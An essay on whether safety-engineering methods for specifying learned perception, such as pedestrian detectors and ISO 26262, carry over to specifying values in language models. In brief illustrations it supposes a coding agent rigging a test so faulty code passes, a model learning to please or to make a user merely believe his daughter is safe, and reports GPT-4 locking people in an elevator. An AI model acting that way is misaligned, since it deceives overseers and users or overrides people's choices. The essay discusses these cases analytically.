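# From specifying learned perception to specifying learned values: which methods carry over

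## Requirements, learned components and learned values

Safety engineering is the work of identifying how a system could injure people, then designing, building and testing the system so that the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of this work is writing requirements, which are statements of what a system or component must do, precise enough for someone to check the finished thing against them. For most of the field's history the components were brakes, valves, relays and ordinary programs, and an engineer could write down how each should behave. Carmakers and others have since put machine learning into such systems, mainly to recognise things in camera images. Nobody can write down in full what makes something a pedestrian, but engineers have found ways to write requirements for these components.

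AI developers now face a task that looks at least superficially similar when they train language models to act on human values, which nobody has fully written down either. Whether the engineers' methods carry over depends on what each method assumes. This section starts with the ordinary procedure that learned components disrupt.

### From hazard to test

In cars the procedure follows ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on the harm that malfunctioning electronics can cause. ISO defines safety in the standard as "absence of unreasonable risk", and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how engineers apply this definition. They first list the hazards, which are events or states of the system that could lead to a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. They rate the risk of each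 hazard from A (lowest) to D (highest) and write a safety goal to address it. Every requirement under the goal inherits this rating, called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and higher ratings require more demanding development and testing methods. Engineers derive functional requirements from the safety goal, then technical requirements, then requirements for the hardware and software. Programmers write the software, and testers check it level by level, from single units up to the vehicle. Engineers draw this process as a V, with the increasingly detailed requirements going down the left arm and the tests going up the right.

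*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, a 2012 paper by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at TÜV SÜD and Bosch, starts from the safety goal that an emergency brake must not activate unintentionally. Engineers can't test this goal until they define "unintentionally". One obvious refinement is that the brake must stay off when the system detects no obstacle. But this already contains an assumption about the world, that braking without an obstacle is the braking nobody wants, and the next refinement has to define which sensor readings count as an obstacle.

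A mistake in one refinement passes down to everything below it. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a court case about an airbag whose designers had represented an accident as acceleration above a certain threshold. Some other events also produce such acceleration, and the system could not distinguish them from accidents. Software can therefore match its specification perfectly and still be wrong, which is why engineers separate verification from validation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes verification as checking that the system is built correctly and validation as checking that it was the right system to build.

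The evidence from all these steps goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that such an argument holds only in the context its writers assumed. For a vehicle, a large part of that context is the operating domain, the stated conditions under which the system is designed to work. If a driver assistance system's operating domain were freeways in daylight and good weather, its safety case would not cover driving on a snowy village street.

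### Why the specification has to be complete

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify each safety requirement completely, so that the specification fixes the correct output for every permitted input. Spanfelner and colleagues explain why the procedure needs complete specifications by treating a system's description as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Engineers can verify the system only for inputs to which the description assigns an output, and test cases come from the same description. If the description assigns no output to an input, nobody can say whether the system's behaviour for that input is right, and engineers cannot trace the code for that behaviour back to the hazard.

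For a long time this was a reasonable thing to ask of carmakers. Anti-lock brakes and stability control depend on the physics of the vehicle, and according to Spanfelner and colleagues the physical models are complete enough to show that the design is free of unsafe behaviour. Systems that interpret traffic, however, have to infer what other road users are doing and predict what they will do next, using assumptions that will sometimes be false. Spanfelner and colleagues do not expect better sensors or more computing power to remove this problem.

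Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that engineers should implement a requirement with an ordinary program if they can specify it completely, and use machine learning only where they cannot. Developers who follow this rule will use machine learning exactly where the standard's central assumption fails.

### Why a training set is no substitute

Most learned perception uses supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples. The training set consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as an image, and each y is its label, usually supplied by a person. Engineers assume that an unknown function f maps inputs to correct labels, and they look for a function h, the model, that approximates f. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a "loss", which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The aim is generalisation, which means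 correct answers on inputs that were not in the training set.

The National Academies committee comes close to calling the training set a specification. It writes that data specify what a learned component should do, but that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. (A single high-definition video frame holds over six million values.) Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases and a training set is a finite list. For example, the rule "The brake stays off when no obstacle is detected" covers every drive the car will ever make, whereas a million labelled images cover only those images. The disagreement is mostly about the word, since both sides hold that something beyond the data has to justify confidence in cases outside the training set. The committee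 names one candidate, an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. It warns that this is difficult to ensure for some learning algorithms.

A finite set of examples would be less of a problem if it were a fair sample of road conditions, but nothing guarantees that it is, and conditions can change after the engineers collect the examples. Dangerous cases tend to be rare, so even a representative training set contains few of them. The committee notes that learning methods make more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for accuracy on common ones. A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. The committee describes a classifier for bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

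Success on the training examples does not count as verification either, because the algorithm has fitted the model to those examples.

### How much of the standard survives

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure the damage. They took the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends for software and asked of each one whether engineers could still apply it under a given condition. For methods of one kind (verification, say) and one ASIL *a*, the score is

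S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods *m* of that kind. C(m) is 1 if the method remains applicable and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is 1 if the method is "recommended" at level *a* and 2 if it is "highly recommended". For example, if a level had two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and the condition ruled out one of the highly recommended ones, the score would be 3/5, or 0.60. The published figures are averages over the four ASILs, whose scores differ little (the standard deviation is at most 0.03).

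| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, uninterpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A model is interpretable if people can follow how it reaches its outputs. Interpretability helps explain why half of the verification methods still work without a specification. Salay and Czarnecki remark that a person walking through the logic of an interpretable pedestrian classifier can spot a blunder unaided, since everyone is an expert on pedestrians. This kind of inspection isn't possible when the model is not interpretable, but testing is barely affected, because a tester with a specification needs only inputs and outputs.

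A neural network trained to find pedestrians has neither a complete specification nor a readable interior, and the table has no row for that combination. The two rows where only one is missing still limit the possible scores. If a method works with both missing exactly when it would work with each one missing on its own, the testing score must lie between 0.49 and 0.52, and the verification score between 0 and 0.26.

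These figures are historical, since they cover the 2011 edition of the standard, and they depend on two researchers' judgement of which methods apply. They measure how much of the usual procedure stops working by counting methods, without estimating how much each one contributes to safety, so they don't show how much more dangerous the car becomes.

### Standards and guidance since 2018

The software part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), is still current, as ISO confirmed in a 2024 review. ISO is revising the wider standard, and in October 2026 it sent a draft of the part on supporting processes to a twelve-week ballot. For machine learning, engineers now have two further documents to work from.

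One is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York announced in *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). It takes developers through six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage supplies part of the safety case. Paterson and colleagues report uses in pedestrian emergency braking, satellite detection of wildfires, and a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients. They say the method still deals primarily with supervised learning for perception and prediction, and that large language models are not their main concern.

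The other is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It adapts to AI both ISO 26262 and a sister standard on harm caused by inadequate sensors or algorithms rather than by malfunctions. ISO concedes in the introduction that AI is too varied, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project has to build its own argument instead, a considerable departure from the older model of a complete specification and a fixed list of methods. ISO already lists the document as due for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered a successor series of full International Standards, beginning with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions. ISO plans to set general requirements in the second part, which later parts can refine for particular methods, including machine learning.

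### How developers put values into models

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it towards the behaviour they want, and much of that training uses people's choices between alternatives or written descriptions of good behaviour.

In a preference comparison, a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r, for how good the response is. A common formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater would choose response A over response B:

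P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a response with a 2-point lead has about an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices raters made. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.

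In engineering terms, a reward model is an ordinary supervised learning model, trained on pairs of responses labelled with raters' choices. Like other such models, it is limited by its training set, which contains a finite number of comparisons and probably few about rare and serious situations. The raters' choices are also only a measurable proxy for what developers want. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. They object that this can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to a choice between two options. They also observe that researchers are replacing human raters with synthetic data and with language models as judges, which may close off other ways for people to contest the values in a model. Because the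 study examines what researchers write, it cannot establish how well preferences work as a proxy, but it suggests that much of the field has not yet defined what preferences are a proxy for.

A behaviour document is a developer's written description of how its model should act. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are the best-known examples. Developers can give such a document to raters as guidance, have another model grade responses against it, or train on the text itself. Although OpenAI calls its document a spec, much of the material in these documents is closer to a safety goal than to a software requirement. If the instruction is to avoid harm, someone still has to define what counts as harm, just as someone has to define what counts as unintentional when the goal is that a brake must not activate unintentionally.

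### Values, intentions and behaviour

An intention, here, is what a person wants done on this occasion. Values are the standards by which the person would judge the outcome on this and many other occasions. Someone who asks an assistant to free up disk space intends it to delete files, but would be appalled to lose the only copy of the wedding photographs, even though the request never mentioned them. Intentions and values can conflict, as for a smoker who values good health but wants to order cigarettes. A preference comparison does not separate them. A rater may favour a response because it did what the user asked or because it was more honest, and the label is the same either way. A requirement that a model should "do what people want" is therefore ambiguous until its author says whether it refers to intentions or values.

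A requirement can also be ambiguous about which part of the system it applies to. In the driving platform that Paterson and colleagues use as their example, a detector labels objects, a database keeps track of them, and a separate decision component controls the brakes. If the detector labels a stop sign correctly and the car still drives through the junction, engineers know to look for the fault in a later component. Language models have no such clear division between components, so this report needs two terms. A value model is a learned component that judges outputs or outcomes as better or worse. Examples are reward models and language models that developers use to grade responses. Acted-on values are what a trained system in fact pursues through its behaviour, whether or not they match the value judgements it gives when asked.

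The two can diverge in more than one way. Suppose a reward model scores long answers slightly too high, and the language model trained on it becomes long-winded. The fault is in the value model, and the acted-on values reproduce it. Now suppose the reward model scored every training conversation correctly, but pleasing the user and helping the user always received the same scores in those conversations. The language model may have learned to please, and the difference will appear only when a user needs to hear something unwelcome. A coding agent might also correctly condemn rigging a test to make faulty code pass when asked about it, but still rig one when the task proves hard. A developer who shows that a reward model agrees with raters on comparisons outside its training set has learned something about the value model, but rather little about what the language model will do.

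## Why "pedestrian" cannot be defined, and whether values are undefinable in the same way

Developers say they train pedestrian detectors and reward models on examples because nobody can write down the definitions. But definitions can fail for different reasons, and a method that copes with one kind of failure may not help with another. Engineers usually give "pedestrian" as the example, and *Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components* (Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses it to illustrate what it calls hard-to-specify concepts. The difficulty also arises outside the car industry. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges.

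### Two attempts at a definition

Dictionaries define a pedestrian as a person going on foot, and transport planners use similar words. H-GAC's *Pedestrian*, a page from Houston's regional planning council, defines one as "a person traveling on foot". A wheelchair user is not on foot, but uses the same crossings and needs the same protection from cars. Kimley-Horn's *Pedestrians*, a page on Chattanooga's traffic systems, therefore covers people on foot or in a wheelchair. This makes the definition a list, and it's hard to see where the list should stop. Someone pushing a bicycle is on foot, but becomes a cyclist at some point while getting on. Someone on a kick scooter has one foot on the board and pushes along the ground with the other.

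The dictionary definition is also of little use to a camera, which records only pixels. Salay and Czarnecki tried describing what a pedestrian looks like instead. Their condition, Ped1, is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected, and is standing. In logical notation they write it as

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

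Here I is the image, ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". The last two terms prevent a program from counting the same leg or arm twice.

Salay and Czarnecki offer Ped1 only as a sufficient condition, one that makes it very likely that an object is a pedestrian. As a definition, it would be both too narrow and too broad. It excludes a person sitting in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and a person whose head is behind a road sign, but includes a shop-window mannequin and a man standing on a scooter. A woman pushing a bicycle satisfies it only if the bicycle doesn't hide one of her legs. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using context to rule out mannequins, by adding that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. This is usually true, but a person arranging the window display is an exception.

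The translation into logic also introduced differences. The formula omits the standing posture, so most wheelchair users satisfy it but fail the version in words. It also leaves the head out of "Connected", so a headless mannequin next to a wig stand might satisfy it. These errors are easy to correct, but correcting them would not make Ped1 a definition, though it can still be useful as a constraint on a detector.

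### The grounding problem

To check whether an image satisfies Ped1, an engineer has to find the legs, and so needs a definition of "leg". A leg might be a limb with a thigh, a knee and a foot, but then the engineer needs definitions of those, and has to decide how to treat artificial legs, legs hidden by long skirts, and the legs of mannequins. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem. Ped1 defines one unspecifiable concept in terms of others, and nothing in the formula connects any of them to pixels. They relate it to the symbol grounding problem in cognitive science, which is the problem of how symbols can get their meaning from anything other than more symbols.

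The proposed remedy is to write the specification in a language closer to the images. A jointed stick figure expresses roughly what Ped1 was meant to express, and a program can compare it directly with the pixels. One such method, the Deformable Part Model, has worked for detecting pedestrians. But developers still train it partly on examples, so the connection between the word "pedestrian" and the world still comes partly from people who labelled pictures.

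### Labelling manuals

People who label images have to decide the hard cases. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines a "person" as a human who would mainly rely on their legs to move "if necessary", a qualification that covers people sitting on benches. Babies also count as persons, although they can't walk, as does someone pushing a bicycle or standing next to one with both legs on the same side of it. People who rely on a device to move are "riders", a class that includes wheelchair users, motorcyclists, horse riders and the drivers of convertibles. The driver of a closed car is labelled as part of the car, because annotators treat whatever they see through a window as part of the surrounding object. By the same rule, a shop assistant and a mannequin behind a shop window would presumably both be labelled as part of the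 building.

Other manuals define pedestrians differently. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, counts people in wheelchairs, on scooters or pushing bicycles as pedestrians, and has annotators draw one box around the person and the object together. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a driving dataset, defines pedestrians as people travelling on foot and puts electric scooters in a separate class.

| Person | "Going on foot" | Ped1, in words | Cityscapes | Scale AI |
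|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a bicycle | Yes | Yes, if all limbs are visible | Person | Pedestrian |
| Standing on a scooter | No | Yes | Rider | Pedestrian |
| Sitting in a wheelchair | No | No | Rider | Pedestrian |

These are decisions rather than discoveries about what pedestrians are, and they can have consequences. For the dataset described in *nuScenes* (2020), annotators used 23 classes. To prepare a detection challenge, the organisers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The nuScenes data card gives 208,240 boxes for adult pedestrians, 2,066 for children, 727 for police officers and 503 for wheelchair users. The last three numbers are all far below the threshold, but the organisers merged children and police officers into "pedestrian" and dropped wheelchair users, even though their class was originally named "human.pedestrian.wheelchair".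 A detector could therefore get a perfect score in the challenge without finding a wheelchair user. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because somebody also judged that police officers, but not wheelchair users, were similar enough to ordinary pedestrians to be merged with them.

Engineers can repair such a gap once they notice it. In *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept*, Barzamini, Shahzad and Rahimi added wheelchairs to a pedestrian dataset that lacked them, and a detector trained on the enlarged dataset found pedestrians more accurately.

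### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next 4.4 seconds it switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

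The classification mattered because the system predicted where an object would go by combining its past positions with a typical goal for its class. The system generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as static. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's past positions. As a result, 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that a woman walking across the road, whom it had classified as a bicycle, would travel along the neighbouring lane.

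The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. The system held off braking for one second, a delay Uber introduced because of concerns about false alarms, then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

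Even the correct classification might not have been enough. Uber's engineers had designed the system to assign pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk, and the woman was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest one. The system could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this, so its staff knew that the assumption about where people cross was false, but the assumption stayed in the software.

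*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the crash as a reason to require that an object's class stay the same over time. It shows a similar failure in six video frames covering a fifth of a second, in which a detector labels someone a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third. In Tempe, a stable classification would have preserved the record of the woman's movement. It would not by itself have corrected the system's assumptions, because the system would still have assumed that anything it classified as a bicycle had the goal of following the lane.

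The crash is often cited in discussions of undefinable concepts, but I think it supports a narrower point, because the woman was not a borderline case. Both manuals in the table cover someone pushing a bicycle, and no human driver who saw her would have wondered whether she was a vehicle. The car failed to recognise a clear case, and then several other protections failed. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the circumstances of the crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation with a dummy and a standard Volvo, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, which makes the car safer without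 a better definition of a pedestrian.

### Vague borders and unforeseen cases

Philosophers have described at least four reasons why a word may be hard to define: vague borders, open texture, lack of grounding and essential contestability. Checking "pedestrian", "intends to cross", "harm" and "fair" against each reason shows how far perception and values share the same problem.

All four terms have vague borders. There is no exact moment when a cyclist getting off a bicycle becomes a pedestrian. A man who drifts towards the kerb while reading his phone may half intend to cross. Nobody can say how much distress amounts to harm, or how uneven a split has to be before it is unfair. People usually deal with vagueness by drawing a line, as the law does with the age of majority. They can accept that the line will be somewhat arbitrary, like the Cityscapes rule about having both legs on the same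 side of the bicycle.

Drawing lines doesn't help with cases that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture" in his essay *Verifiability* (1945). He asked what we would say about a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew gigantic. Our rules for using the word "cat" don't settle whether it is one, because we made them without such a creature in mind. If we added a rule about size, there could still be other unforeseen cases that the definition didn't settle. H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, the rule doesn't settle whether it is allowed. Hart argues that this happens because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to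 foresee.

Hart's second reason applies to the value terms but not to the driving terms. When hoverboards appeared, engineers may not have known whether to call their riders pedestrians, but they knew that a car should not hit them. Similarly, if teenagers start stepping towards the kerb to make driverless cars stop, engineers may not know whether to say they "intend to cross", but they will still know that a car should not hit them. With "harm", a new case can leave the aim open as well. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that imitates a customer's dead mother, and the customer talks to it every evening. Whether this harms her depends on how much comfort matters compared with accepting the loss, and existing uses of the word "harm" don't settle that. "Fair" is open in the same way. Both kinds of term therefore have open texture, but new cases are easier to settle when everyone already agrees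 on the purpose of the word.

### Grounding and the pointers problem

Examples can ground "pedestrian" fairly well, because two people can look at the same image and, if necessary, go back to the street and check. An intention to cross isn't visible, so an annotator has to infer it from posture and gaze. Later frames show whether the person crossed, but someone who stayed on the kerb may have meant to cross and waited because the car was coming too fast.

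Definitions of "harm" lead back to similar words, such as "injury" and "interests", and definitions of "fair" lead back to "due" and "deserve". Instruments can detect some harms, such as a broken leg on an X-ray, but not whether a remark humiliated someone. As with pedestrians, developers can still supply examples, and they do so when they collect preference comparisons.

A further difficulty, described by the alignment researcher John Wentworth in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), is that people's values are about latent variables in their own models of the world. These are things that people never observe directly, such as other people's feelings. An AI system has a different model with its own variables. To pursue a person's values, the system needs some way of translating its variables into the person's, and nothing guarantees that one exists.

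A father wants his daughter to be safe at school, not just to believe that she is. Forged messages from her teacher would make him believe it even if she weren't. If developers train a system on his approval, they are training it on what he believes. Another man might want his late grandfather, who he thinks is watching over him, to be proud of him. If nobody is watching, nothing in the world corresponds to the grandfather's pride. Someone has to decide whether the system should ignore the wish, act as if the belief were true, or help the man with something related, such as keeping a promise he made to his grandfather.

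Grounding connects a word to inputs, whereas the pointers problem is how to connect something in one model of the world to something in another when the inputs are only evidence about it. Perception has a version of this problem, since a driver cares about a child hidden from every camera behind a parked van. But investigators can usually find out afterwards whether a child was there, and people's models of the world differ little in what counts as a child.

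There are also reasons for optimism about values. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and use words like "unfair" much as people do. Wentworth has also explored the hypothesis that different minds studying the same world tend to arrive at many of the same concepts. If that holds for the concepts people care about, much of the pointers problem may be solvable. Cases like the grandfather's pride would remain, because there a more accurate model only makes it clearer that there is nothing to point to.

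### Disputes that a definition cannot settle

The last of the four reasons comes from W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), whose examples include art, democracy and social justice. People on all sides use such a word for something they value, but the thing has several parts, and they disagree about which matter most. Gallie holds that these disputes are genuine and that each side can support its position with respectable arguments, though no argument will settle the dispute.

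People can still have such a dispute when every term is precisely defined. Suppose a bank uses a program to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and it has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would default, and in group B, 20 would. In each group, the program flags 80 per cent of those who would default, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
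|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Share of good borrowers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, which seems fair, but a good borrower in group A is four times as likely to be turned away as one in group B, which seems unfair. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this conflict is general. When the groups' default rates differ, an imperfect program cannot equalise all three of these measures across them: the reliability of its flags, the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags, and the share of defaulters it misses. Each measure has an exact definition, but people can still disagree about which of them fairness requires the bank to equalise.

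"Pedestrian" is rarely contested in this sense. Cityscapes and Scale AI could swap their rules on wheelchairs without anyone giving up a conviction about what pedestrians are, and disagreements over whether someone intends to cross are mostly about the facts. Rahimi and colleagues propose extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for hard-to-specify concepts. That is a reasonable hope for pedestrians, but a benchmark for fairness would have to be built on one side's view. "Harm" is in between. Everyone agrees that a broken leg is a harm, but people disagree about whether a blunt answer about a parent's chances of survival is one.

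The labelling of pedestrians is contested too. Disabled people have good reason to complain when a benchmark leaves out wheelchair users, and their complaint is about more than wording. Carmakers can meet it without settling the definition, by making cars avoid everyone regardless of how they travel, though such caution can cause false alarms, which worried Uber. The bank has no equivalent option, because whichever quantity it equalises, it leaves another unequal. An AI developer who tries to avoid everything that anyone considers harmful has a similar problem, since refusing to answer a medical question can also do harm.

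Contested cases are common in the data that developers use to teach values. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on work by Buyl and colleagues that sorts preference comparisons by what the developer's stated principles imply. In some comparisons, the principles favour the same response. In a large portion, they conflict or favour neither response, so the label has to come from somewhere else, such as a tie-breaking rule or the annotator's own judgement. These conflicts differ somewhat from the disputes Gallie meant, because a single annotator can face one without an opponent. But annotators who rank the principles differently will resolve the same conflict differently. Anyone who reads the Cityscapes definitions can see that they class wheelchair users as riders and can object to it, whereas a preference label doesn't show which principle was overridden.

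Perceptual concepts and values therefore share vague borders, open texture and the lack of grounding, although the pointers problem makes grounding harder for values. Engineers have built useful pedestrian detectors despite all three problems, which gives some support to the view that learned perception is good news for learned values. Essential contestability belongs mainly to values, and more examples do not remove it. Before training a model on fair and unfair lending decisions, someone would have to decide whether to label the bank's treatment of groups A and B fair.

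## Partial specifications: constraints without a definition

Some requirements on the bank's program can be written without deciding what fairness is. For example, an applicant should not get a different answer because a clerk retyped the form in capitals. Engineers use similar constraints for pedestrian detectors. ISO 26262 requires a complete specification, but Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers of a learned component instead write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements on the data.

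### Conditions, invariants and equivariants

Treat the detector as a function F that takes an input I, such as an image, and returns an output F(I), such as "yes" or "no". A partial specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition, and F meets it if

for every input I: if I satisfies the precondition, then the pair (I, F(I)) satisfies the postcondition.

The specification may allow several outputs for some inputs. It must allow at least one for every permitted input, since otherwise no component could meet it. If it allows exactly one for each permitted input, it is a complete specification.

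For a yes-or-no detector, the simplest constraints are sufficient and necessary conditions. Ped1, the description by body parts, is a sufficient condition, so the detector must answer "yes" to anything that satisfies it. Salay and Czarnecki's example of a necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, so the detector must answer "no" to anything taller. Like Ped1, the height limit holds only with high likelihood, since a stilt-walker in a parade can exceed it and still be a pedestrian. The detector may give either answer for the many people and objects that are under 8 feet tall but don't satisfy Ped1, such as wheelchair users and dustbins.

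Even these two conditions can conflict. A ten-foot statue of a standing man satisfies Ped1, which requires a "yes", but exceeds the height limit, which requires a "no". Engineers can fix this by adding the height limit to Ped1.

An invariant is a change g to the input that should not affect the output, so a program F given an input I should satisfy F(g(I)) = F(I). Shifting an image one pixel to the right should not change a pedestrian's label, and neither should snow or dusk. An equivariant is a change to the input that should produce a matching change g′ in the output, written F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). If a program lowers the resolution of images, rotating the input by 90 degrees should rotate the output by 90 degrees.

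Hekmatnejad and colleagues write constraints for video. One requires the system to classify a new object within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. A relaxed version requires it to classify the object properly in at least four frames out of five. Others require that objects do not teleport between frames and that every three-dimensional box contains at least one point from the laser scanner. A program can check some of these constraints without knowing the correct labels. The team ran such checks on public driving datasets and found inconsistencies in the labels.

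A detector that outputs "no" for every input would satisfy the height condition and every invariant. Of the constraints above on a yes-or-no detector, it would violate only the sufficient condition.

### What engineers do with an incomplete description

Salay and Czarnecki list five uses for a partial specification, running from data collection to the finished car.

- **Data.** A "pedestrian" label on something twelve feet tall is probably a mistake. Engineers can also use an invariant to make new examples, by adding artificial snow to summer images and keeping the labels.
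- **Choice of model.** Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image, so they cope well with objects that change position.
- **Training.** Developers can add a term to the loss that grows when the model breaks a constraint.
- **Verification.** After training, engineers can test whether the model meets the constraint, or sometimes prove it.
- **Operation.** A monitor can check each output on the road and trigger a fallback if it finds a violation.

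One fallback uses only the height limit. When the detector has low confidence, a simple program treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This rule would cause far too many false alarms if the car applied it to every object in a street, but it causes far fewer if the car applies it only to doubtful ones.

### Replacing the requirement with a stronger one

Engineers can sometimes avoid a word they can't define, such as "pedestrian". According to Salay and Czarnecki, they can't precisely specify "detect pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and implement it with radar, laser scanners and ordinary programming. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians. A learned pedestrian detector can still improve the driving, but safety no longer depends on it.

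The substitution works only if meeting the stronger requirement guarantees that the system meets the original one, and if the system can still do its job. Salay and Czarnecki give a case where it fails. If the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it has to identify which is the pedestrian.

### Prohibitions as necessary conditions

Behaviour documents contain constraints that resemble the height limit. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. Users and developers cannot override instructions at the highest level, "root", which are mostly prohibitions. One of the document's red lines is that nobody should ever use the models to help create biological weapons. An acceptable response therefore does not help anyone build such a weapon, but many bad responses also meet this condition.

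This part of the method carries over fairly well. People who disagree about euthanasia and taxation can agree on a ban on biological weapons, just as people who disagree about scooters can agree on the height limit. Compliance with the ban is harder to check, because a program can measure height but has to interpret a response to decide whether it "helps" someone make a weapon. This is the grounding problem again, and developers generally use another learned model to judge the response, which may have the same blind spots as the model it monitors.

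A model that refuses every request satisfies all the prohibitions, like the detector that always answers "no". Developers therefore also need sufficient conditions, which identify requests the model should help with. OpenAI supplies some of these through examples, such as one in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) where a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response helps with the plan right away, while a response that first raises the ethics of selling tobacco counts as a violation. But an example covers one request, and someone still has to judge which other requests are similar enough to treat the same way.

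Prohibitions can also conflict, leaving no permitted output. OpenAI's 2025 solution was for a model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. This works only if inaction is always permitted. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, for example, forbids a robot to let a human come to harm "through inaction". In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator, under Asimov's laws, during a lockdown for a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there now risked doing more harm than good.

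### Consistency as an invariant

Developers can test moral judgements for invariance by changing a detail that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes. Some of these tests are uncontroversial. For example, if a rater compares responses A and B, swapping their order on the screen should switch the verdict between "first" and "second", so this is a test of equivariance.

A reward model that scores each response separately automatically satisfies this constraint. Under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, P(A over B) and P(B over A) add up to 1 whatever the scores are. A language model that reads both responses in one prompt may not satisfy it, because it can favour whichever response comes first. Choosing the reward model for this reason is like choosing a convolutional network because an object can appear anywhere in an image.

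Tests of moral content are harder, because someone first has to say which facts are morally irrelevant. People agree that a pedestrian is still a pedestrian in snow, but they disagree about whether it matters that a doctor killed a patient rather than let him die, or that someone chose to save her own child. If a developer requires that a loan decision stay the same when the applicant's race changes, supporters of affirmative action may object that race is sometimes relevant.

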